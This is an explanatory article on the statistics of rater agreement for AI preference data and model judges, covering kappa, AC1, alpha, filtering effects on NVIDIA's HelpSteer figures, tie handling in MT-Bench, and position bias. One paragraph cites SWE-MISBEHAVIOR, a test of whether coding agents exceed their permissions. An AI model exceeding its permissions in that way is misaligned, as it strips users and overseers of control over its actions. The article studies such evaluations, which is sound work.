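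Zhao and colleagues report a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918 for their 200 pairs with equivalent answers, where raw agreement was 92%. They also built 100 pairs with only a slight difference in quality. Agreement on these was 96% and AC1 was 0.958, but both people preferred the intended better response in just one pair. Zhao and colleagues correctly interpret this as evidence that the difference was too small for people to see. In a training set, the same AC1 could mean that labellers had agreed on almost no preferences.

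Blaming a low kappa on the paradox can also end an investigation too early. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents exceed their permissions, attributes most of its negative kappas to rare violations. But it also found that model judges and people disagreed mainly on runs with very long logs, perhaps because the models lost track of what the agent had used. Rarity explains why a few disagreements moved kappa so far, and the long logs may explain why those disagreements happened. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, which lets readers see the conflict, but it relies on the two higher figures when it calls the labels reliable.

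### What to report

Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, suggest reporting two or more measures, which should support the same conclusion. Kappa and AC1 usually won't on skewed labels, because skew widens the gap between them. A developer who calculates several coefficients and picks one could report any value from 0.23 to 0.89 for the same 100 comparisons. Geijer and colleagues also warn that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared, so a higher value after switching from one to the other doesn't show that the labels have improved.

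A report on agreement should therefore contain four things:

1. **The full table of counts.** Readers can calculate all of the measures above from it.
2. **Raw agreement, with its definition.** Zec and colleagues, who recommend always using AC1, list an AC1 of 0.881 beside observed agreement of 0.842 for one question. Chance correction can't raise agreement, so the pair looks impossible. The 0.842 counts only trials on which all three evaluators agreed. Averaged over pairs of evaluators, agreement was 0.895.
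3. **One coefficient, chosen before labelling starts.** For kappa, the developer should also choose between position labels and model labels in advance. If the developer prefers AC1, the report should say why guessing is a more likely source of chance agreement than a shared habit.
4. **Agreement on the rare label, with the number of cases behind it.** The 0.29 in the example rests on 12 pairs in which at least one person preferred the baseline. Two more shared verdicts for the baseline, in place of two for the new model, would have raised it to 0.44.

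If the rare label has too few cases to support a conclusion, changing the coefficient won't help. The developer can add pairs that the baseline is likely to win, choosing them without looking at the labellers' verdicts, and measure agreement on those pairs separately. Mixing them into the original batch would raise kappa by making the labels more even, as the table of equally accurate labellers shows. The result would also no longer describe the data the project normally produces.

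## What value is good enough, and can published values be compared?

How high kappa needs to be depends on how the preference labels will be used, and the popular scales that call one value "moderate" and another "substantial" have little justification. Comparing published values is also risky. NVIDIA reported weighted kappas of 0.489 and 0.878 for the same labelling project. The second is higher because NVIDIA had discarded the labels and pairs with the most disagreement.

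### The Landis and Koch bands

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, proposed the best-known scale. Wongpakaran and colleagues list it beside two others:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | Fleiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| 0–0.20 | Slight | Poor | Poor |
| 0.21–0.40 | Fair | Fair | Poor |
| 0.41–0.60 | Moderate | Moderate | Intermediate to good |
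| 0.61–0.80 | Substantial | Good | Intermediate to good up to 0.75, then excellent |
| 0.81–1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good | Excellent |

Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. Their 1977 paper doesn't recommend the scale to practitioners, although Honda and Ohyama write that it does.

In the example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans sorted patients' records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, and kappa was 0.297, or "fair". When Landis and Koch counted neighbouring classes as agreement, kappa for the same diagnoses rose to 0.789, or "substantial".

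### Krippendorff's thresholds

Krippendorff's thresholds, usually quoted as 0.8 for good reliability and 0.667 for tentative conclusions, are stricter. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 threshold to a remark in Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Researchers in that field often label two features of a text and test whether they are correlated. Krippendorff observed that such correlations tended to be insignificant when the labels had an alpha below 0.8.

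Computational linguists adopted the rule in the 1990s and also applied it to kappa. Krippendorff had been cautious about 0.667, and he later called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". The thresholds are still in use. For example, ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* helps users plan for a minimum alpha of 0.667, 0.8 or 0.9.

These thresholds have a better origin than the Landis and Koch bands, because they began with an observation about how unreliable labels affect a result. But that result was a correlation between two hand-labelled variables, and preference labels are rarely used that way. Krippendorff also assumed that the disagreement was random.

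None of the early OpenAI figures for pairwise comparisons would reach even the lower threshold. Yet InstructGPT's training labels, with chance-corrected agreement of about 0.45, helped produce a model whose responses people strongly preferred to GPT-3's.

### Why the bands do not transfer

A band made for kappa has a different meaning when a developer applies it to another coefficient. In the study by Wongpakaran and colleagues, one pair of clinicians agreed on 17 of 19 patients when diagnosing antisocial personality disorder. Kappa was 0.441 ("moderate") and AC1 was 0.870 ("almost perfect"). Geijer and colleagues consider the Landis and Koch labels inappropriate for AC1 for this reason. The gap between labels is wider in the earlier comparison of a new model with a baseline, where agreement on the same 100 pairs would be "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

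Weighted kappa has the same problem, since changing the weights moved the two neurologists' agreement up two bands. A band for weighted kappa would have to specify the weights and the scale, but the common bands specify neither.

A value of 0.5 counts as "moderate" on every scale Gwet reviewed in his handbook chapter *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, although it isn't statistically distinguishable from zero when two people have each sorted ten items into two categories. Two labellers who toss coins will agree on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time, for a corrected value of 0.6 or more. Gwet proposes estimating the probability that the true value lies in each band of the scale, and claiming only the highest band that the true value reaches or exceeds with at least 95% probability. This accounts for sampling error, but the bands themselves are still arbitrary.

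### Setting a threshold by use

*Assessing Agreement Using Cohen's Kappa* sensibly says that good agreement depends on how people will use the assessments. For preference labels, a developer can start from the share of wrong labels the project can tolerate.

Suppose every pair has a better response, the two positions win equally often, and each labeller is right with probability a on every pair, making mistakes independently. Two labellers then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², and kappa is (2a − 1)². The usual thresholds translate as follows:

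| Kappa | Raw agreement | Accuracy of each labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 70.5% | 82% |
| 0.61 | 80.5% | 89% |
| 0.667 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 95% |

If the developer wants at most 10% of labels to be wrong and buys one label per pair, each labeller must be 90% accurate, which requires a kappa of 0.64. If three people label each pair and the developer takes the majority, 80.4% accuracy is enough, and the required kappa falls to 0.37. The developer could therefore accept "fair" agreement or need "substantial" agreement for the same project, depending on how many labels they buy per pair. Real labellers share habits and make most of their mistakes on the same hard pairs, so these figures are minimums.

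Other uses need other thresholds. A developer estimating which of two models wins more often can tolerate many random labelling errors. If one model is better in 60% of pairs and labellers are 84% accurate, its measured win rate will be about 57%. The better model still leads, though by less, and labelling more pairs will make the lead clearer. When studying the comparisons a model loses, the threshold should instead apply to agreement on the rarer label.

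A single threshold is most misleading when the labels are used to train a reward model, because the kind of disagreement matters as much as the amount. Reidsma and Carletta simulated this for a different labelling task with five possible labels. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, trained a neural network on 2,000 items and tested it on the rest.

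When the mistakes were random, the network's predictions matched the correct labels better than the corrupted ones, even at low values of kappa. When the simulated labeller overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and looked more accurate than it was when tested on labels with the same bias. This inflation appeared only below a kappa of about 0.55 if the labels were very easy to predict from the data, but could appear above 0.8 if they were hard to predict.

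A preference project with a kappa of 0.5 and scattered mistakes may have better data than one with a kappa of 0.8 whose labellers all favour longer responses. Reidsma and Carletta recommend looking for patterns in the disagreements before worrying about the exact value. This can reveal only habits that some labellers lack, because a habit they all share produces no disagreement.

### How filtering changed NVIDIA's figures

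Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, describe the processing behind the two NVIDIA figures. Three to five people judged most pairs, using the same six grades as in NVIDIA's later dataset. The grades ran from −3 (Response 1 much better) to 3, with no zero. The researchers then filtered the labels in three steps:

1. They kept the three most similar labels for each pair. From −3, −1, 2 and 3, they would keep −1, 2 and 3.
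2. They dropped a pair if its three remaining labels spanned more than two points. The pair above spans four, so it goes. This step removed 10% of pairs.
3. They averaged the three labels, rounded the result to the nearest whole number and dropped every pair that came to 0, such as −1, −1 and 1. This removed 22% of the pairs that were left.

| Labels included | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|
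| All | 0.489 |
| After steps 1 and 2 | 0.843 |
| After step 3 | 0.878 |

On the Landis and Koch scale, agreement went from "moderate" to "almost perfect". Readers can see this effect only because Wang and colleagues report all three values and explain each step. They interpret the first increase as a sign that removing outliers effectively improves agreement. Removing outliers certainly raises the coefficient, but it would do so even if the labels were meaningless.

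The rules also guarantee that, in each of the 7,118 remaining pairs, all the retained labels favour the same response. Labels on opposite sides of zero are at least two points apart, so −1 and 1 are the only opposing labels that can survive step 2 together. Any three labels that mix them average one third or minus one third, which rounds to 0, so step 3 removes the pair. The 0.878 is below 1 only because people differed about how much better the preferred response was.

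Steps 2 and 3 together removed about 30% of pairs. In each removed pair, even the three most similar labels did not all favour the same response.

### High agreement from coin tosses

Suppose five labellers each toss a coin to choose between two responses. Their kappa is 0, give or take sampling error. With only two options, at least three of the five labels for each pair must match. If the developer keeps three matching labels for each pair, raw agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, even though the developer drops no pairs.

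Four coin-tossers sometimes split two against two, so three matching labels aren't always available. Kappa after the same selection is 0.5. With three coin-tossers, there is nothing to select and kappa stays at 0. The number of labellers per pair therefore affects kappa after filtering, even when nobody has read the responses.

On a six-grade scale the effect is weaker, because five random labels usually don't include three identical ones. If all six grades are equally likely, three or more people choose the same grade on only 21% of pairs. Elsewhere, the three most similar labels are merely close together. How much this helps depends on the coefficient:

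| Five people labelling at random | Before selection | After keeping the three most similar labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice, kappa | 0 | 1 |
| Six grades, ordinary kappa | 0 | About 0.3 |
| Six grades, quadratic weighted kappa | 0 | About 0.8 |

Quadratic weights restore most of the inflation because they treat close labels almost as matches. At least three of the five people must favour the same response, and grades that favour the same response are at most two steps apart. The average squared gap is about 1.0 between the retained labels, against 5.8 between labels drawn at random from the whole set, so weighted kappa is 1 − 1.0/5.8, or about 0.8. NVIDIA's rule against wide spreads would not remove any of these pairs.

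The 0.489 that Wang and colleagues calculated before any selection shows that NVIDIA's labels were much better than random. The 0.843 is weak evidence on its own, because meaningless labels from five people per pair could produce nearly the same number.

### What filtering can achieve

Filtering can still improve training data. Suppose labellers choose the better of two responses 84% of the time and make independent mistakes. If a developer collects one label per pair, about 16% of the labels will be wrong. If three people label every pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous ones, about 60% of pairs remain, and fewer than 1% of those have the wrong label. The improvement may be worth losing 40% of the pairs. Wang and colleagues say they filtered their data for a similar reason, to avoid training on pairs whose preferred response they couldn't estimate with confidence.

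They trained a reward model on the filtered preferences and on separate ratings of the same responses. In October 2024 it ranked first among more than 140 models on RewardBench. This shows that the data was useful despite a raw kappa far below 0.667, but not how much the filtering helped.

However, the remaining pairs are no longer typical. They include fewer close calls and fewer cases in which people want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that differences in what people want cause disagreement more often than simple error does.

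The developer can check how reliable the filtered labels are by asking a new person to judge a random sample of the surviving pairs and comparing the two sets of labels. The new labels must play no part in deciding which pairs survive. In the example with five coin-tossers, a sixth would match the "unanimous" label only half the time.

### Comparing published values

Six published figures for human preference data all use quadratic weighted kappa:

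| Dataset | Labels | What the calculation includes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Two strengths each way, plus a tie | Four labels per pair | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two scores from 1 to 5 | All labels, including those NVIDIA discarded | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Six grades, no tie | All labels | 0.489 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Six grades, no tie | Most similar labels, without widely split pairs | 0.843 |
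| HelpSteer2-Preference | Six grades, no tie | As above, without pairs averaging 0 | 0.878 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Six grades, no tie | Most similar labels, without widely split pairs | 0.890 |

Zhang and colleagues calculated the first two figures. Because they were studying disagreement, they restored the pairs that NVIDIA had removed from HelpSteer2, raising the total from about 10,000 to 12,000. NVIDIA's own figure for HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores was 0.791.

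Filtering explains only part of the gap between 0.791 and 0.389. NVIDIA compared labellers' scores for single responses, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared the difference between each labeller's scores for two responses, which is harder to agree on. If one labeller scores two responses 4 and 5 and another scores them 5 and 4, they differ by only one point on each response but prefer opposite responses.

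NVIDIA collected HelpSteer2's scores and the direct preferences in the same task, so the gap between 0.389 and 0.489 doesn't show that one team of labellers was better. People may agree more when they compare responses directly, but the two scales also differ, because subtracting scores can produce a tie and the six preference grades don't include one.

#### NVIDIA's two preference datasets

Wang and colleagues' paper on HelpSteer3-Preference gives its 0.890 beside the earlier dataset's 0.878 (the last two rows of the table), but only the 0.890 includes pairs that average 0. The earlier dataset's value with those pairs included is 0.843, which is a better match and makes the increase 0.047 instead of 0.012. The processing still differs slightly, because the later project removed a pair if anyone had marked both responses as invalid, while the earlier one removed only that person's label.

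Nor does the larger increase show that people agreed more closely. Weighted kappa also rises when labellers use more of the scale, because labels drawn at random then lie further apart. The subsets of HelpSteer3-Preference illustrate this:

| Subset | Standard deviation of preferences | Quadratic weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| General | 2.042 | 0.896 |
| STEM | 2.056 | 0.894 |
| Code | 1.923 | 0.897 |
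| Multilingual | 1.700 | 0.857 |

With quadratic weights, the disagreement expected by chance grows with the square of the labels' standard deviation. If labellers on the general subset had disagreed as much as those on the multilingual subset, the wider spread of their labels alone would have raised kappa from 0.857 to about 0.90. By this calculation, the difference in spread is enough to account for the whole gap between the subsets, but the calculation is rough because the published deviations describe averaged preferences, not individual labels.

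Wang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the different spreads. One company supplied the labellers for the first three subsets and may have trained them to give stronger judgements, while another supplied the multilingual labellers. The multilingual prompts may also have been easier, leaving smaller differences between responses. In either case, the lower kappa is poor evidence that the multilingual labellers were less careful.

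#### What a report must state

Readers need at least seven details before they can compare one value with another. The right-hand column shows how a project might report them.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Label set | Six grades of preference, plus an option to mark both responses as invalid |
| Ties | No tie option, and no pairs removed for averaging 0 |
| Weights | Squared distance, with the two "slightly better" grades one step apart |
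| Filtering | None for the main value; a second value after filtering, with the rule and the share of labels and pairs removed |
| Item selection | 500 pairs drawn at random from the production data, before anyone labelled them |
| Coefficient | Krippendorff's alpha, with three labellers per pair |
| Interval | A 95% confidence interval that treats each pair as one unit |

If the details differ, the only reliable way to compare the two values is to recalculate both in the same way, which requires the individual labels. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 originally published only combined labels for each pair. Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones with the support of the datasets' creators, so other researchers can now recalculate agreement for both datasets.

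## How should a model judge's agreement with people be measured?

A model judge's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other on the same pairs and how the calculation treats ties. In the best-known study, one judge's agreement with people was 85% or 66%, depending on whether ties counted. For some projects, agreement is the wrong measure. A developer with a trusted answer key can measure accuracy instead, and where people disagree with each other, one person's label is a poor standard for evaluating a judge.

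### GPT-4 and the 85% figure

Much of the early confidence in model judges came from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six language models answer MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects such as writing, maths and coding. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers in pairs. The researchers treated the 58 people as experts. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%.

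Both figures leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie. They then calculated agreement in two ways. The first includes every vote, so two random judges would agree a third of the time. The second includes only comparisons in which both judges chose a winner, so random judges would agree half the time.

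| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, first part | 66% of 1,343 votes | 85% of 859 |
| Two people, first part | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 |
| GPT-4 and a person, second part | 66% of 1,325 | 85% of 864 |
| Two people, second part | 67% of 707 | 82% of 474 |

On the first part of the questions, GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, by 4 percentage points without ties and 3 with them. On the second part, it was a point behind when ties were included. The margin of error on the 4-point lead is also about 4 points, even if every vote was independent. GPT-4 therefore matched people about as well as they matched each other, but these figures don't show that it did better.

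The table also implies that agreement about ties was low. On the first part, 484 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person included at least one tie, and both called a tie in only about a third of them. When two people were compared, both called a tie in just over a quarter of the cases where at least one did. The instructions may partly explain GPT-4's disagreement with people, because the voting page asked people to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4's prompt offered a tie without that advice. The rule for conflicting verdicts also created ties that GPT-4 had never called.

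### What leaving out ties can hide

Zheng and colleagues also compared three judges with votes from Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% of 3,066 votes | 87% of 1,944 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% of 3,061 | 83% of 1,567 |
| Claude | 53% of 3,062 | 84% of 1,475 |

GPT-4 leads by about 10 points when ties count, though the judges score similarly in the last column. The weaker judges probably changed their verdicts more often when the order of the answers changed, which produced more ties. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, Claude gave the same result in both orders only 23.8% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4. Leaving out ties means a judge isn't scored on the pairs where it shows no consistent preference.

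The opposite problem arises when a judge hardly ever calls a tie. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with people's votes on about 5,100 pairs of answers from models that can search the web. People called ties on about 32% of pairs, including those where they thought both answers were bad, but GPT-4.1 did so on only 4.25%. The published counts imply that GPT-4.1 and people agreed on about 68% of the pairs where both chose a winner, but on only about 48% of all pairs. Because GPT-4.1 called so few ties, it could not have agreed with people on more than about 72% of pairs.

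Again, the instructions differed. GPT-4.1 was told to call a tie if the answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information, whereas people could call two quite different answers equally good or equally bad. A developer should give people and the judge the same rule for ties, then report agreement with and without ties, along with the share of pairs that remain when ties are excluded. Here that share was about two thirds.

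### A gap too large for chance correction

Mixing the two treatments of ties can make chance correction look far more severe than it is. *Reliability without Validity* tested 21 model judges and collected about 541,000 judgements on three benchmarks. It reports that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge, a gap it calls "kappa deflation" and attributes to chance correction. It puts chance agreement at about one third, because the labels are "A", "B" and "tie", and concludes that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48.

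With chance agreement at one third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or about 0.78, not 0.48. Even with chance agreement at one half, kappa would be 0.70. A kappa of 0.48 would require chance agreement of about 71%. With two labels, one would have to account for more than 80% of verdicts, yet the paper describes the labels as balanced.

A likelier explanation is that the two figures cover different pairs. The paper's raw agreement leaves out pairs that people called ties, but the paper does not specify whether its kappa does the same. Suppose that kappa includes them. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had a raw agreement of 84.8% and a kappa of 0.489, the gap then has two parts:

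1. With chance at one third, a kappa of 0.489 implies raw agreement of 1/3 + 0.489 × 2/3, or about 66%, on all pairs. Restoring the ties therefore lowers agreement by 19 points.
2. Correcting 66% for chance gives 0.489, which accounts for the other 17 points.

On this reading, about half of the gap is unrelated to chance. This is an inference, but Zheng and colleagues' results support it, since GPT-4 also agreed with people on 66% of MT-Bench votes when ties counted. If the newer judges called fewer ties than people did, chance agreement would be a little above one third and the implied figure might be 68%, so the share of the gap unrelated to chance would barely change.

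Krippendorff's alpha falls below kappa when two sides use the labels at different rates. On MT-Bench, alpha was lower than kappa for all 21 judges, by 0.005 to 0.020. On RewardBench, where the answer key has no ties because one response is always correct, the two were identical to three decimal places. This pattern would be expected if the MT-Bench kappas included ties and the judges called fewer of them than people did.

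RewardBench also shows how much chance correction should lower agreement figures. With the order of the responses randomised, kappa should be close to 2p_o − 1, where p_o is the raw agreement. The table below compares the kappa expected from each raw figure with the one in the paper.

| Judge | Benchmark | Raw agreement | Expected kappa | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | RewardBench | 94.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
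| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 88.3% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 8B | RewardBench | 82.9% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | MT-Bench | 84.8% | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 83.2% | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B | MT-Bench | 81.0% | 0.72 | 0.41 |

Across all 21 judges, the formula is never off by more than 0.05 on RewardBench, but it is too high by 0.26 to 0.32 on MT-Bench. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, contrary to the paper's explanation that they raise it and so make the gap widest on MT-Bench. At 85% raw agreement, correcting for chance subtracts 7.5 points if chance agreement is one third and 15 points if it is one half, so chance correction alone would make the gap smaller on MT-Bench than on RewardBench.

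When people prefer one response, these judges choose the same one 79–85% of the time. Much of their disagreement with people is about which pairs are ties, and the experts in 2023 disagreed about that too. A developer who takes a kappa of 0.48 to mean that the judge often picks the wrong winner may therefore try to fix the wrong problem.

MT-Bench also leaves little room to separate good judges from mediocre ones. The kappas imply that the 21 judges agreed with people on roughly 58–67% of all pairs, while the experts agreed with each other on 63–67%. Kappa ranged only from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs labelled for objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. *Reliability without Validity* sensibly recommends testing a judge on both kinds of benchmark before using it.

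### A consistent judge can still be biased

In repeated runs on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself at an alpha of 0.992, the highest of the 17 judges tested for consistency. It also had the largest position bias, at 0.192, where 0 means neither position has an advantage.

The scale of the bias figure is unclear. *Reliability without Validity* defines it as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour one position, when the judge sees every pair in both orders. By that definition, one position won about 69% of the time. Without ties, at least 38% of Qwen's verdicts would have changed when the order was reversed, but the paper reports 18.9%. The published bias may instead be the difference between the two positions' shares. The share of changed verdicts is easier to interpret. The order decided the result on nearly one pair in five on MT-Bench and on 37% of pairs on JudgeBench.

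Skewed labels can also make a judge's self-consistency look impressive. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had judges assess the same responses in six languages. Hardly any of the responses to requests for advice were refusals. When labelling whether each one was a refusal, two of the judges matched their own labels in other languages 99.89% of the time, but alpha was 0.00.

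A developer can check for position bias by running the judge on every pair in both orders and counting how many verdicts change. Running it several times in the same order will not reveal the bias.

### When there is an answer key

A developer who knows the right answers can measure a judge's accuracy directly. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that chance correction is irrelevant when the truth is known. They consider judges that label one response at a time, for example by checking whether it breaks a safety rule, and recommend this measure:

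balanced accuracy = (sensitivity + specificity)/2

Sensitivity is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. The two measures get equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always giving the more common label.

In one of their examples, two judges label 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations. The kappas below follow from the same counts.

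| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 83 | 63 | 47 |
| Acceptable responses passed, out of 917 | 784 | 848 |
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 89.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |

Judge B has the higher accuracy and kappa, but it misses nearly half of the violations. Judge A has the higher balanced accuracy and is the better choice for comparing how often two models break the rule. The difference a judge measures between the models is the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.61 for A and 0.49 for B. If the models' true violation rates are 5% and 15%, judge A will show a gap of about 6 percentage points and judge B about 5.

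Judge B may be better for other purposes, such as estimating the violation rate or producing a list of flagged responses with few false alarms. Judge A flags 133 acceptable responses as well as the 63 violations, so its flags would give a violation rate of 19.6%, compared with 11.6% for judge B and a true rate of 8.3%.

Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the judge that was best at ranking five models in 75% of cases, compared with 68% for plain accuracy. The simulated judges ranged from perfect to worse than guessing, a wider range than most developers would consider, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

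They limit their argument for balanced accuracy to single responses and consider plain accuracy suitable for preference pairs. When the order of the two responses in each pair is random, accuracy and balanced accuracy are nearly the same. In a preference project, balanced accuracy is therefore most useful for yes-or-no rubric criteria. It also requires correct reference labels. RewardBench and JudgeBench provide labels meant to be correct, but MT-Bench's votes record only what particular people preferred.

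### When people disagree with each other

Some pairs have no single right answer, even for one labeller. If one response is warmer and the other more precise, a labeller might consider either a reasonable winner. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). A labeller who has to choose will pick one response, and a judge that assesses the pair in the same way may pick the other.

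Forced choices hide how often this happens. Imagine two groups of labellers judging the same pair:

| Which response could reasonably win? | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only Response 1 | 60% | 30% |
| Only Response 2 | 40% | 10% |
| Either | 0% | 60% |

If the people who would accept either response split evenly between the two, 60% of each group will choose Response 1. The two groups' labels look identical, although the first group is sharply divided and most of the second think the choice doesn't matter. Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many such mixtures fit the same forced choices unless the instructions specify what to do when more than one answer is reasonable.

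Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one, and comparing the judge with people on how often each answer is marked. They tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by the new method. In an earlier version of the study, with eight models, the best judge of toxic comments ranked seventh when they measured agreement with forced choices.

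The 31% is a worst case, and it rests on an assumption about people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers modelled which other answers people would have accepted. They measured this for the judges, whose answers varied widely. When a judge had labelled a summary as not fluent, the estimated chance that it would also have accepted "fluent" ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. The study is therefore good evidence that judges settle unclear cases differently from one another, but weaker evidence of how much this distorts comparisons with people.

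For preference pairs, the simplest remedy is a tie option with a clear instruction to use it whenever either response could reasonably win. If a developer already has forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of label on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with full data. If that is impossible, they recommend comparing the judge's label shares with people's instead of reducing people's labels to a majority. When people split 60 to 40, a judge that always picks the majority's choice agrees perfectly with the majority label but doesn't reflect the split.

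### Comparing the judge with people on the same pairs

A model judge's agreement with people should be compared with people's agreement with each other on the same pairs. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, based on 859 votes, while experts agreed with each other 81% of the time, based on 479. The second count is smaller because agreement between people can be measured only on pairs that at least two of them judged, and those pairs may have been easier or harder than the rest. Leaving out ties makes the two sets differ more, because each comparison then drops different pairs.

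To compare a judge's agreement with people fairly against the agreement among people, a developer needs an overlap set in which at least three people label every pair independently. These people need to use the same rubric and tie rule as the judge. For each pair, the developer calculates the share of matches between people and the share of people whose label matches the judge's, then averages each share over all the pairs. To find the margin of error on the difference between the two averages, the developer can resample the pairs at random many times, keeping each pair's labels together, and recalculate the difference each time.

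The labels must also stay independent of the judge. When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the expert GPT-4's reasoning. The experts found it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. An agreement figure should use only the original votes, because a revised vote partly measures how persuasive the judge is.

Even on the same pairs of responses, a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than they are. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three people who vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. Similarly, if 90% of people prefer Response 1 in every comparison, two random people will agree 82% of the time, while a judge will agree with a random person 90% of the time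 just by always choosing Response 1.

The paper therefore adds a ceiling for the judge: how often a person agrees with the majority of people. On the first part of the questions, the ceiling was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's 85% without ties is about halfway between the human figure and the ceiling, but its 66% with ties is far below the ceiling.

That ceiling is probably too high, because each person's own vote helps form the majority. When two people disagree, the paper's method for split votes counts each as half in agreement with the majority. If only two people judged each pair, 81% agreement would produce a ceiling of about 90%, and 63% agreement would produce a ceiling of about 81%, which are the published values. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time and have a ceiling of 75%, though no judge could expect to match them more than half the time.

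A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other still may not be interchangeable with a person. Suppose three people label 100 pairs, agree unanimously on 70 and split two to one on the other 30. Two of them agree, on average, on 80% of pairs. A judge that agrees with the majority on all 30 split pairs but disagrees with all three people on 10 of the unanimous ones also has an average agreement of 80% with each person. A developer should read those 10 pairs first, so the judge's agreement on unanimous pairs should be reported separately.

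## Why do labellers disagree, and when is the rubric at fault?

Labellers may disagree because the rubric is vague, but also because a prompt is unclear, two responses are about equally good, some labellers are careless, or people want different things. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't show that the rubric is at fault. Better instructions can raise agreement a great deal. In the cleanest experiment so far, people with a short definition reached a kappa of 0.15, while people with detailed guidelines reached 0.78 on the same items. But a rubric can settle a disagreement it didn't cause, so developers can't tell from this result whether their own rubric is the problem.

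### Seven causes of low agreement

Low agreement between human labellers has at least seven possible causes, and only the top row below is a fault in the rubric itself. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) points out that many people treat disagreement among model judges as a sign of an unclear rubric.

| Cause | Example | Could a better rubric settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric silent on a trade-off | One response is more accurate, the other is easier to follow, and the rubric asks for both | Yes, by ranking the two |
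| Ambiguous prompt | A user asks for a five-day trip to Switzerland without giving a budget | Partly, with a rule for unclear requests |
| Nearly equal responses | Two correct answers differ only in phrasing | Partly, with a tie option or a tie-breaking rule |
| Careless or unqualified labellers | A labeller misses a factual error | No |
| Different tastes or values | One labeller enjoys a joke that another finds crude | Only by telling labellers to set their own views aside |
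| No settled preference | A labeller picks one response today and the other next week | Sometimes, by giving a reason to choose |
| Skewed labels | One model wins nearly every pair, so kappa is low despite high raw agreement | No |

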